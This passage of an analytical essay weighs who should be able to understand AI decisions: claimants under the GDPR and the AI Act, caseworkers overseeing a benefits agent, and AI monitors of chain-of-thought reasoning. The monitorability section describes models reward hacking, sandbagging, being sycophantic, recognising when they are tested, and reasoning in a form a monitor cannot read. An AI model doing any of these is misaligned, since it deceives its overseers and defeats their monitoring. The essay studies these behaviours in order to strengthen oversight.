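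If a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on people, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this was a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it is, and addressed what form the explanation should take.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not given her enough information to understand how it had arrived at the score. The city authority in charge of enforcing the ruling then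 decided that the agency had done enough, although it had given her no new information.

CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert to decide what information she should receive. The expert's list, which would have suited a skilled reader, included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the result, the agency would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

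The GDPR gives people a right to express their point of view on such decisions and to contest them, and the EU judges reasoned that people can't do this properly without understanding the reasons. CK could therefore demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system did not excuse a failure to explain it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her, it had to explain why.

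Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that some of the information was a trade secret. An organisation that claims this must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that EU law did not allow such a general exclusion.

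So the ruling provides for two readers, at least where secrets are involved. The customer gets a plain explanation, and an official with wider access can check it. This is sensible because a plain explanation is hard to verify from the outside. CK had a concrete reason to doubt hers, since the phone company had turned her down despite an apparently excellent score, but most people will not have such a reason.

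### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most kinds of high-risk AI system, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. "Any affected person" can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk uses would very probably cover the benefits agent, because it includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits.

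Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It adds to the GDPR mainly by covering decisions in which a person takes part. If a caseworker properly reviewed the hold and confirmed it, the decision might no longer be fully automated, and the cleaner could lose her right to an explanation under the GDPR. She could still rely on Article 86, because the caseworker would have used the agent's output.

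In December 2026, however, she can't rely on it yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define these high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then no system counts as high-risk, so the right doesn't apply to any decision. The European Commission explained this consequence to member states when the delay was still a proposal, in slides reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay became law on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

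The cleaner may have to wait even longer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended transitional rules. Under these rules, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. If the office put its agent into service this year and never redesigned it, the cleaner might have no Article 86 right before then.

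The wording also leaves the reader's abilities unspecified. Golden's puzzle about "any person skilled in the art" applies here too, since "any affected person" could mean a typical claimant or the one who struggles most with the letter. Someone also has to choose the "main elements" of a decision, and whoever wrote the cleaner's letter presumably thought the main element was the difference between two income figures.

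### The cleaner's letter again

Suppose she follows the letter and sends her five payslips for May. Each is for €278, so they total exactly €1,390. She has understood every word of the letter, yet she has apparently proved that she under-declared her income. The letter is clear enough for her to know what to do next, but not for her to contest the decision.

The EU judges' suggestion about different data might not help. The office could write that it would have paid the claim if she had declared €1,390. This is true and easy to understand, but it encourages her to declare more than the rules require next time, which would probably reduce her benefit.

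A better letter would say that the agent had added up five weekly payments, while the office's rules count four weeks' pay as a month. Most adults could see the problem with that. This letter would also come much closer than the original to explaining the principles "actually applied". If an ordinary reader must be able to understand the decision well enough to contest it, the office has to disclose the fact that would have exposed the fault, but nobody has to teach the cleaner how the agent works.

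She still sees only her own claim. She can't tell from any letter that the agent is holding the claims of everyone paid weekly, and the office may correct hers without asking why the mistake happened. Claimants who are busy, ill or intimidated may not contest at all. Mistakes in a claimant's favour are even less likely to be found, because few people complain about money they should not have received. An office that relied on claimants to find its errors would see a biased sample of those errors.

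### When a simple explanation misleads

An explanation short enough for an ordinary reader can omit what matters. "Equal weighting" was short and plain, but it did not explain why the agency had judged CK not creditworthy. Fresz and colleagues cite Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, who argue that an explanation always reflects somebody's selection of details, and that only disclosing the model itself allows proper scrutiny.

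*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how even a true explanation can mislead. In its example, a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account applies for a loan. The bank refuses and tells her that she would need $14,000. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome. It is very close to what the EU judges suggested for CK.

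She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000, or a higher income, can't hurt, and that being two years older makes no difference. Either assumption could be false. For one model that Günther and colleagues plot, the advice involves working more hours, but working even more than suggested turns the approval back into a refusal. The applicant can't tell from the explanation whether her bank uses a model like that.

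They propose that the provider work out how far the advice holds and say so. Let *f(x)* be the model's score for an applicant with features *x*, such as age and savings, and let *t* be the score needed for approval. A suggested profile *c* is stable if each feature has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, with *l < c < u*, such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u.

An *explanation card* states the limits of its advice in words. One example, based on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and build up 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the advice holds as long as her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account. A new job or another dependant might change the result, but her housing doesn't affect it. The card is a few short paragraphs long, and the applicant needs no statistics to use it.

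This answers part of the objection well, because the provider can examine the model and the applicant can't. But the example uses a decision tree, a fairly simple model whose limits are easy to state. For a complicated model, an honest provider might have to write on the card that the advice holds only if almost nothing changes. That would be disappointing, but an applicant would be better off knowing it before she spent two years saving.

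The rest of the objection is harder to answer with better letters. A provider can also misdescribe its model on a card, and a regulator has to check the card against the model to find out. Even if explanations are written for ordinary readers, someone more skilled has to verify them, as the EU judges' arrangement for trade secrets already assumes.

### Readers below the average

The average-consumer standard also leaves out people who understand less than average. Under EU consumer law, the average is expressly not a statistical one, so a court need not ask how many people fall below it. Hinrichs and De Hert report a long-standing complaint that the law moved from protecting the weak to protecting the ordinarily attentive. Some scholars would go further and treat everyone as potentially vulnerable, particularly online, where companies can detect and even create people's weaknesses.

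Choosing a narrower group partly meets the objection. Like the US commission, EU consumer law uses the average member of a particular group when a seller targets that group. It does the same when a practice would distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the seller could reasonably have foreseen this. The GDPR regulators likewise expect organisations that know they serve vulnerable people to account for those vulnerabilities. But every group has its own weaker readers. A standard based on the average benefits claimant, who may read the office's language well enough, doesn't help a claimant who can't read it at all.

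Negligence law has a better answer in *Haley v. London Electricity Board* (1964). Workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and laid a long-handled hammer across the approach as a guard. It would have stopped a sighted pedestrian, but a blind man missed it with his stick, fell and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held that blind people walked alone in London often enough that the workmen should have expected one, even though the average pedestrian could see. By the same reasoning, an office that knows some of its claimants can't read the language of its letters should plan for them, even if the average claimant can read it.

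A regulator could make the standard more precise by setting a pass mark, the share of recipients who must be able to use a letter. If an office writes to 40,000 claimants and nine in ten can use the letter, 4,000 can't. The regulator might accept that failure rate for a reminder about office hours but reject it for a letter that stops someone's income. It could also set a separate minimum for groups the office knows are at risk, so that good results among confident readers don't hide bad results in those groups.

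Simplifying the letter until all 40,000 could follow it would bring back the first problem, because the five paydays would eventually be cut. The office would do better to keep them, offer translations, and print the phone number of someone who can open the file and explain it. *Montgomery* also supports this, since the judges expected doctors to talk with their patients, not just hand them a leaflet. A claimant who can't read the letter would then depend heavily on how well the person who answers the phone understands the agent.

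## The case for the people who actually oversee the system

When a claimant rings the benefits office about a letter, the caseworker who answers has a queue of held claims, about ten minutes for each, and perhaps half a day's training on the AI agent. If the agent is wrong, she can release the money before the claimant's rent is due. On this view, her understanding should decide whether the agent is understandable, because she is the one overseeing it. A specialist might have found the fault after a week with the logs, but that doesn't help the claimant if the office has no such specialist.

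The caseworker is also well placed to notice mistakes, because she sees dozens of holds a day while she can still reverse them, and she knows the office's four-week rule. The cleaner sees only her own claim, and the outside auditor may not arrive until the payment is months late.

### Whom the AI Act expects to understand

The EU AI Act largely takes this position. Its main provisions on the subject, Articles 13, 14 and 26, divide the work between the *provider*, which develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

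Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and its instructions to be "comprehensible to deployers". In the running example the deployer is the benefits office, whose lawyers, technicians and caseworkers would each understand different parts of the instructions. Article 13 doesn't specify which of them has to understand them. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, describes explainability as making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers, which is a good deal more than enabling them to interpret its output.

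The instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy. Someone paid weekly has five paydays in at least four months of every year, so a careful provider could have foreseen the problem with the cleaner's claim. But the instructions don't have to describe the person they are written for.

Article 14 is about individuals. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

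- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule sets no standard for how competent these people must be.

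Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The deployer can still organise its own staff and resources, so the office decides how many caseworkers to employ and how long they get for each claim.

These duties are somewhat circular. The provider has to enable oversight by whoever the deployer assigns, while the deployer has to assign people competent enough to carry out the measures the provider has chosen. Neither article sets a level of competence that either party could plan for.

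### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties binds the benefits office yet. Eduverse's copy of the amended Act shows that the postponement to December 2027 covers all three articles. For AI in regulated products, they will not apply until 2 August 2028.

A weaker duty about staff knowledge does apply. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Legislators thought a strict duty was unsuitable for some organisations and especially burdensome for small ones. The office could probably comply by running a general AI course that never mentioned pay cycles.

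Official guidance doesn't yet settle how capable the overseer should be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The Act also relies on harmonised standards, and systems that conform to these technical standards are presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

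DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of a European draft standard, covers human oversight. It has headings on helping "designated persons" interpret outputs, on training material for them, and on testing for automation bias. It also has headings on reaction times and overload, which matter a lot to someone with ten minutes per claim. However, the only heading on reviewers' competency is in the part on remote biometric identification. DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, that is, providers.

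### Simplify the system or train the reader

If a caseworker can't follow the agent, the provider can simplify it or the office can train her. Suppose the provider sells the agent to 50 offices with 40 caseworkers each. A one-day course for all of them would take 2,000 working days, and new staff would need it too. The provider would only have to change the screen once to list each payment and its date. But the provider may not know that this office counts four weeks as a month, and the office can teach that rule in a minute. It therefore makes sense for the provider to show the paydays and for the office to teach the rule.

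Training also can't supply facts that only the provider has. Günther and colleagues discuss SHAP, a common method that assigns each input a number for its contribution to a result. A caseworker who saw a large number next to "payroll income" might conclude that a slightly lower income would have released the claim. For a complicated model this may be false, and she couldn't tell that from the number. A course on SHAP could teach her to be suspicious, but she would still need the provider to examine the model and tell her what she could conclude in this case. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose are meant to make providers responsible for doing this.

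Providers have a commercial reason to push the burden onto deployers. Suppose the provider's instructions say that reviewers should be able to query payroll tables and reconcile pay periods. The provider tests the screen on six payroll accountants, who find 57 of 60 wrongful holds (95%). The office's caseworkers find 33 of 60 (55%). The provider can argue that supplying competent overseers is the deployer's job, and the office can answer that its caseworkers have two years' experience and passed the provider's own course. Both have followed a plausible reading of the Act, but the system is understandable to payroll accountants, whom the office doesn't employ.

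The wording gives a court some grounds to reject the provider's argument. Article 14 refers to the people actually assigned to oversight, not to anyone who could in theory do it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble under which the provider's measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that these people have the necessary competence, training and authority. This supports rejecting the argument but doesn't settle the matter, because a recital guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself.

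A more reliable fix would be to make the provider describe the assumed reader in the instructions, including how long that reader has for each case. An office could then compare the description with its own staff before buying. If the provider wrote "payroll accountant, thirty minutes per claim", the office would know it needed different staff or a different product.

### What understanding contributes to oversight

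Even a caseworker who understands the agent perfectly may not oversee it well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the caseworker could lack it |
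|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | She releases the claim, but the software puts it back on hold overnight |
| Epistemic access | "Sufficient knowledge of their decision situation" | She can't see how many paydays the agent counted |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and follow it through | After 40 near-identical claims, she can't keep her mind on the next |
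| Fitting intentions | A real intention to reduce risk, with due regard to other interests | Her manager rewards her for clearing the queue, and she stops looking for mistakes |

Understanding the system gives the caseworker only part of the epistemic access she needs. She also has to know what she can do about a wrongful hold, what would happen if she did it, and which outcome would be best. Sterz and colleagues list factors that usually help or hinder oversight, and they link a system's understandability only to epistemic access, one of their four conditions. They think training could help with all four, for instance by teaching people to notice when their attention is slipping, which is a reason not to rely entirely on simpler screens.

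On their account, the first three conditions together also make someone morally responsible. A caseworker who could not have discovered the fifth payday would therefore not be to blame for missing it, even if her name was on the decision.

They compare the conditions with Article 14 and find that it covers the first three reasonably well but contains little about intentions. They also criticise it for mixing concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations. More importantly for the benefits agent, Article 14 mentions interpreting the system's output but not its input. The output on the cleaner's claim, that her declared income is lower than her employer's figure, is easy to interpret. The fault is in how the agent turned five payments into a month's income, and a caseworker could find it only by looking at the payments.

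Sterz and colleagues leave "sufficient" open because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different levels of oversight. That is reasonable for a general theory, but a regulator would still have to set a threshold.

### How well overseers catch errors

The research that Sterz and colleagues review is mixed. People sometimes accept a machine's mistakes and sometimes override it when it is right. Sterz and colleagues also cite Green, who examined 41 policy documents on human oversight and argues that an institution should have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

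One study they cite in favour of human overseers looked at work much like the caseworker's. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how workers at a child-abuse hotline used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They seem to have managed this because they knew things about the families that didn't depend on the score, not because they understood the model.

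Explanations don't reliably have the same effect. In a study that Sterz and colleagues cite among the sceptical evidence, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If that happened at the benefits office, a clearer explanation of why the agent put a claim on hold could make the caseworker worse at noticing that the hold was wrong.

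Reliability also makes oversight harder, because a busy caseworker can rationally spend her attention elsewhere if the agent's holds are nearly always right. Sterz and colleagues borrow the term "learned carelessness" from Parasuraman and Manzey for the inattention that can follow when nothing goes wrong for a while. The agent makes this mistake only in months with five paydays, so the caseworker could easily go three months without seeing it and learn to trust the agent.

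Some remedies look promising. Practising on examples of a system's errors can help people spot them later. Making people think about a case before they see the machine's answer seems to reduce the answer's influence on them, though they like the system less. Another approach lets the machine decide when only one answer is plausible and hands the case to a person when there are several. For some tasks, people who choose from the machine's shortlist are more accurate than people who choose freely. Handing over only the ambiguous cases would not have helped the cleaner, though, because the agent treated its five-payday total as certain and would have held her claim without consulting anyone.

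Most of this work concerns systems that give a person a score, a label or a recommendation. An overseer has more steps to check when an agent has already read the form, searched the payroll records and stopped the payment. The older studies are good evidence that having a human present isn't enough, but a regulator can't safely use them to assume a detection rate for such an agent.

### The caseworker in a month with five paydays

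When the cleaner's claim reaches the caseworker, the screen shows the cleaner's declared income, the employer's figure and a recommendation to keep the hold. The two figures differ by exactly one week's pay. If the screen also lists five payments of €278 with their dates, the caseworker has a good chance of seeing what happened, because she knows the four-week rule. If it shows only the two totals, she has to open the payroll record and count the payments, which is hard to make time for with other claims in the queue.

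The fault also makes her queue longer. Suppose 3,000 of the office's claimants are paid weekly and the agent holds all their claims. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 500 hours, or about 18 working days for a team of four working seven hours a day. A manager might well cut the time to two minutes per claim, so that the work took less than four days, but the caseworkers would then have the least time per claim in the month when they most needed it.

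Even if caseworkers met the pass mark and found 90 of every 100 wrongful holds, 300 people would still go unpaid. But if one caseworker noticed the same mistake recurring and told somebody who could act on it, the office could release all 3,000 claims together. So it matters a lot whether caseworkers can compare similar holds and report a pattern, which a test that scored them on one claim at a time would not measure.

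Once it applies, Article 26 could require the office to act on such a report. If the office has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the supervisory authority without undue delay, and suspend the agent. But caseworkers see only the claims that the agent holds, so they would miss those it wrongly pays unless the office also sent them a sample of paid claims.

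### When the staff are poor

Suppose the office replaces its experienced caseworkers with temporary staff, who find only a third of the wrongful holds. If a system is understandable only when the actual staff understand it, the agent has become less understandable, though nobody has changed it. The provider could be in breach because of a customer's hiring decision. Or a regulator might expect less of the overseers, in which case the office would have lowered the standard by hiring people who couldn't meet it.

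The usual reply is to require a minimum competence, much as English courts do with learner drivers. A regulator could base that minimum on the words "necessary competence" in Article 26. The office would then be at fault for assigning staff below the minimum who miss the errors, but if staff above it miss them despite having enough time, the problem is probably the system.

The office could tell the two cases apart by giving each caseworker some old claims on paper, with every payment listed and no recommendation from the agent. A caseworker who can't apply the four-week rule to these claims isn't ready to oversee anything that uses it. The agent's screen needs work if a caseworker applies the rule correctly on paper but misses the fifth payday on the screen.

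This brings back an imagined person, since somebody has to decide what a minimally competent caseworker knows. But it still improves on a purely imagined expert, because the office can check named employees against the description and retrain or reassign those who fall short. The minimum has to cover working conditions as well as knowledge. Article 26 requires "the necessary support", which a regulator could reasonably read to include time. Otherwise, an office could appoint excellent caseworkers and give them two minutes per claim.

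A minimum can also be set too high to be useful. If only a payroll accountant with half an hour could catch the agent's mistakes, an accurate minimum would require that much skill and time, but few offices could afford it for every held claim. An office that couldn't would have to give its caseworkers better tools or stop letting the agent hold claims they can't check.

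## The case for an overseer equipped with AI

Suppose the benefits office receives 40,000 declarations a month and its agent works through them in five days, or 8,000 a day. If the agent writes 3,000 words of notes and reasoning on each claim, it produces 24 million words a day. A caseworker who read 15,000 words an hour, seven hours a day, would need about 229 working days to read one day's output, and training could not close that gap. On this view, the reference overseer should be a person with AI tools, or an AI monitor, because requiring an unaided reader would leave nearly all the material unread.

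A monitor could also compare held claims with one another, which caseworkers can't do because they see one at a time. Software that read everything could sort the holds by pay cycle and find in minutes that the agent had held every weekly-paid claim in May. The material may also become harder to understand, as well as longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that direct human supervision gets harder as AI systems exceed human performance, and that developers would ideally have "trusted but weaker monitors" to oversee the stronger systems.

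Giving the caseworker an AI assistant is very different from making the AI the reader. With an assistant, she still decides whether the hold was right, and only the "tools" entry in her description changes. If an AI monitor is the reader, the "identity" entry changes too, and a system could count as understandable even if nobody at the office understood it. The EU AI Act assigns oversight to people, so under Article 14 an office could probably use a monitor only as a tool.

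### Monitorability

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text the *chain of thought*. A monitor can read it alongside the agent's actions and final output. OpenAI defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to "predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior". The property might be misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as using a hint.

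Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* gives the example of an agent that reasons faithfully in French while its monitor reads no French. The reasoning contains all the necessary information, and a monitor that reads French could use it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which builds on that paper, call this a failure of legibility. In a failure of faithfulness, the relevant information is missing.

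Missing information doesn't always matter, though. An agent doing long multiplication may not write down that two times two is four, but a monitor can fill in that step and still follow the calculation. For much the same reason, patent law lets inventors leave out what a skilled reader knows. But somebody has to make sure the knowledge shared by the agent and the monitor is correct, and for the benefits agent that knowledge includes the office's four-week rule.

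*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines both legibility and coverage by what a human reader could do with the text. OpenAI's definition allows any monitor, so scores based on it mean little unless the developer names the monitor. The default monitor in *Monitoring Monitorability* is GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own reasoning models, set to high effort, which makes it reason for longer.

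### How the evaluations work

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 test environments. The benefits agent would be a suitable subject for any of them.

In an *intervention* evaluation, testers change one thing in the agent's environment and see whether the monitor can work out from the chain of thought why the agent behaved differently. The office could run the cleaner's claim 30 times with four paydays in the payroll record and 30 times with five, which is the number of runs that Guan and colleagues use for each version. Suppose the agent holds the claim 3 times out of 30 with four paydays and 27 times out of 30 with five. The estimated effect of the extra payday is the difference between the two rates:

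0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

The monitor then has to find evidence in the agent's reasoning that the fifth payday caused the holds. About three of the 27 holds would probably have happened anyway, so even an excellent monitor shouldn't attribute all of them to the payday.

A *process* evaluation uses a task with only a few routes to the answer, such as a mathematics problem that people can solve only with certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify which one the agent took. Calculating the cleaner's monthly income would work as a test, because the three routes the outside auditor tried give different totals. The tester can therefore tell from the agent's total which route it took and mark the monitor's answer.

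An *outcome-property* evaluation needs a property of the output that testers can measure reliably by other means. OpenAI's example is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing it properly. The office could apply its four-week rule to every held claim and have the monitor predict which holds were wrong.

OpenAI's score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², is

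g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that only just met the caseworker's pass mark, spotting 90 of 100 wrongful holds and overruling 5 of 100 correct ones, would score 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that guessed, flagging a random share *p* of cases, would score *p*(1 − *p*). That is at most 0.25, the score for tossing a coin, and it is zero if the monitor flags everything.

However, monitors with the same score can differ in the errors they make. A monitor with the two rates reversed would also get 0.855, but it would miss half as many wrongful holds and raise twice as many false alarms. The score also doesn't reflect how common wrongful holds are. If 20 of 1,000 holds in a normal month are wrongful, the first monitor would catch 18 of them and flag 49 of the 980 correct ones. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, and a busy caseworker might start ignoring them. A regulator would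 need both rates and some idea of how often the fault occurs.

Chance can also distort the score. In the original paper, one evaluation of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse than one can, seemed to show that a model had become harder to monitor late in its training. When Guan and colleagues looked again, they found that the model had mostly stopped responding to the intervention. Many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and the monitor lost points for not finding sandbagging that hadn't happened.

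The revised method splits each set of 30 runs into 18 and 12. A problem counts only if the effect estimated from the 18 runs exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. The score comes from the other 12, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate it. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, the method gives no score. Under this rule the apparent decline disappears, because the later results are too unreliable to report. An auditor who gets a poor score should therefore first check that there was something for the monitor to find.

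### What a better monitor adds

OpenAI compared many monitors of the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning models did better when they put more effort into monitoring. When the agent was the smaller o4-mini, extra effort helped more if the monitor could see the chain of thought than if it saw only the actions and the answer.

This is the best evidence for the position, because the agent stayed the same while a stronger reader learned more from it. If the office tested its agent's records only on caseworkers or on a weak monitor, it might conclude that information was missing when the reader had merely missed it.

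Effective monitoring still depends a great deal on the agent. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and those that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match the abilities of a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the cost of choosing the smaller model a *monitorability tax*. An office could therefore ask its provider for an agent that is easier to monitor before paying for a better monitor. However, OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once and measured the models' abilities on mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off could differ for benefit claims.

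A more capable agent isn't necessarily easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a weak and inconsistent relationship between capability and monitorability. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the correlation was positive in coding but negative even in mathematics.

OpenAI also tried asking agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This generally helped, especially when an agent had reasoned only briefly the first time. The reasoning behind the agents' answers was more useful to the monitor than the answers themselves. The work is preliminary, but an auditor would have good reason to ask for both the answers and the reasoning.

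None of this shows how well a monitor would catch the office's pay-cycle fault. Monitorability was very low in one test of sycophancy, where a model tries too hard to please the user, so results can be good on average but poor for a particular behaviour. OpenAI also warns that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The office would need to run its own evaluation on claims with known errors.

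That became easier in April 2026, when Guan and colleagues released the code for computing the score and most of the datasets, leaving out some evaluations that rely on private or restricted data. OpenAI also added results for several older models to its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's testing. It said it would report results for new frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. An outside auditor repeating the tests still needs the agent's full chain of thought, which not every developer provides.

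### Does the skilled person use AI?

Patent lawyers have argued for years about whether the "skilled person", the imagined reader used to judge whether an invention is obvious, should have AI. Abbott argues in *Everything Is Obvious* that once research in a field routinely involves inventive machines, the skilled person should become a person using such a machine, or simply the machine. As machines improve, more inventions will look obvious to this reader. Eventually all of them might, which would end patents as they now exist.

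A 2018 reply to Abbott on the patent-law blog Written Description accepts that the standard should change as invention gets cheaper, but doubts that a new imagined reader is the right way to change it, because few cases seem to depend on the reader's level of skill. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen's later count of court opinions gives some support to that doubt.

The US courts have since moved part of the way towards Abbott. In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a health technology case, the Federal Circuit accepted that the skilled person could use machine learning generally, including in ways that the earlier documents had not described. Ni (2026) discusses the case in *The Struggling Hypothetical*, a study of AI in drug discovery, and thinks the skilled person in that field should have AI tools too. Ni also points out that courts have treated a technique as arguably routine even when it takes a lot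 of time and money.

Some drug companies object. Ni reports that Amgen, which lost the antibody case, considers a person with AI to have extraordinary rather than ordinary skill. Villasenor argues that the most advanced tools are often too expensive for most inventors. Both arguments depend on how widespread the tools are, so they will weaken as the tools spread.

Ni's more serious difficulty is deciding how good an *ordinary* AI tool is. Drug companies keep their best models and data secret, while the skilled person, the law's imagined researcher, can use only public information. The skilled person may therefore be much less capable than real researchers, and an invention may look surprising only because of that person's worse tools. Gurgula has proposed using the best available model instead, following an English case from 1989 that allowed a hypothetical team "the best available equipment".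 Ni replies that US law requires ordinary skill, and that years later nobody may be able to tell which model was best at the time.

Under Abbott's machine benchmark, a court would consider whether a standard machine could reproduce the invention without undue experimentation. The result would depend on the machine's training data and how many attempts the court allowed. Ni recommends giving up the obviousness test for new drugs once AI tools are advanced and widespread. The patent office would instead judge whether a drug was both inventive and commercially viable, with technical advice from the drug regulator.

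Kahwaji (2025), in *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System*, would keep the skilled person human but update the tools that person is assumed to have. Kahwaji argues partly that there was too little evidence that AI would soon be capable and autonomous enough to justify a machine standard, but that argument quickly became outdated. Kahwaji's distinction between access to tools and education or experience has held up better. Even a well-trained reader may be unable to reproduce an AI-assisted invention without the AI. Likewise, if an auditor can follow a developer's file only with a particular monitor, the developer should have to name that monitor and make it available.

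The US patent office has so far kept its conventional definition of the skilled person, as someone without a wide-ranging AI tool, even in the AI models it uses itself, according to *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, a note by the law firm Vorys on an official briefing. Officials said they were still watching the case law.

The comparison with obviousness can mislead, because the incentives are reversed. A patent applicant usually wants a less capable skilled person, to whom fewer inventions look obvious, while the developer of an AI agent wants a more capable overseer, who can make sense of a worse file. Enablement again fits better, because a more capable reader helps the applicant meet that requirement. Ni cites Liu's argument that AI tools can help drug companies enable broader claims by reducing the experimental work. With a good enough model, a reader might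 finish in an afternoon the "research assignments" that lost Amgen its case. A regulator that gives the overseer better tools should therefore expect developers to explain less.

### Asking a model of the right date

If the skilled person does use AI, a patent office could find out what the AI would have told them. Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues consider how this might work at the European Patent Office in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*. Examiners there normally identify the technical problem that an invention solves and ask whether the solution would have been obvious to the skilled person. They could put the same problem to an archived model released before the application date. For an application filed in September 2023, the model could be Llama 2, which Meta lets anyone download and keep.

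The practical objections are considerable. A model can give different answers to the same question, depending on its settings and a random starting number, so it is unclear whether an invention would be obvious if 3 of 100 runs produced it. Someone would also have to decide who runs the test and whether they may reword the question. Gierse and colleagues also raise the problem of hindsight, since people can formulate the technical problem only once they know the invention. They concluded in autumn 2025 that, on the prevailing view, the EPO's skilled person did not yet routinely use generative AI.

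Hindsight would also affect a test at the benefits office. A monitor told to look for mistakes about pay cycles would probably find the five-payday rule quickly. A fairer test would give it only the instructions the office would have written before anyone knew about the fault.

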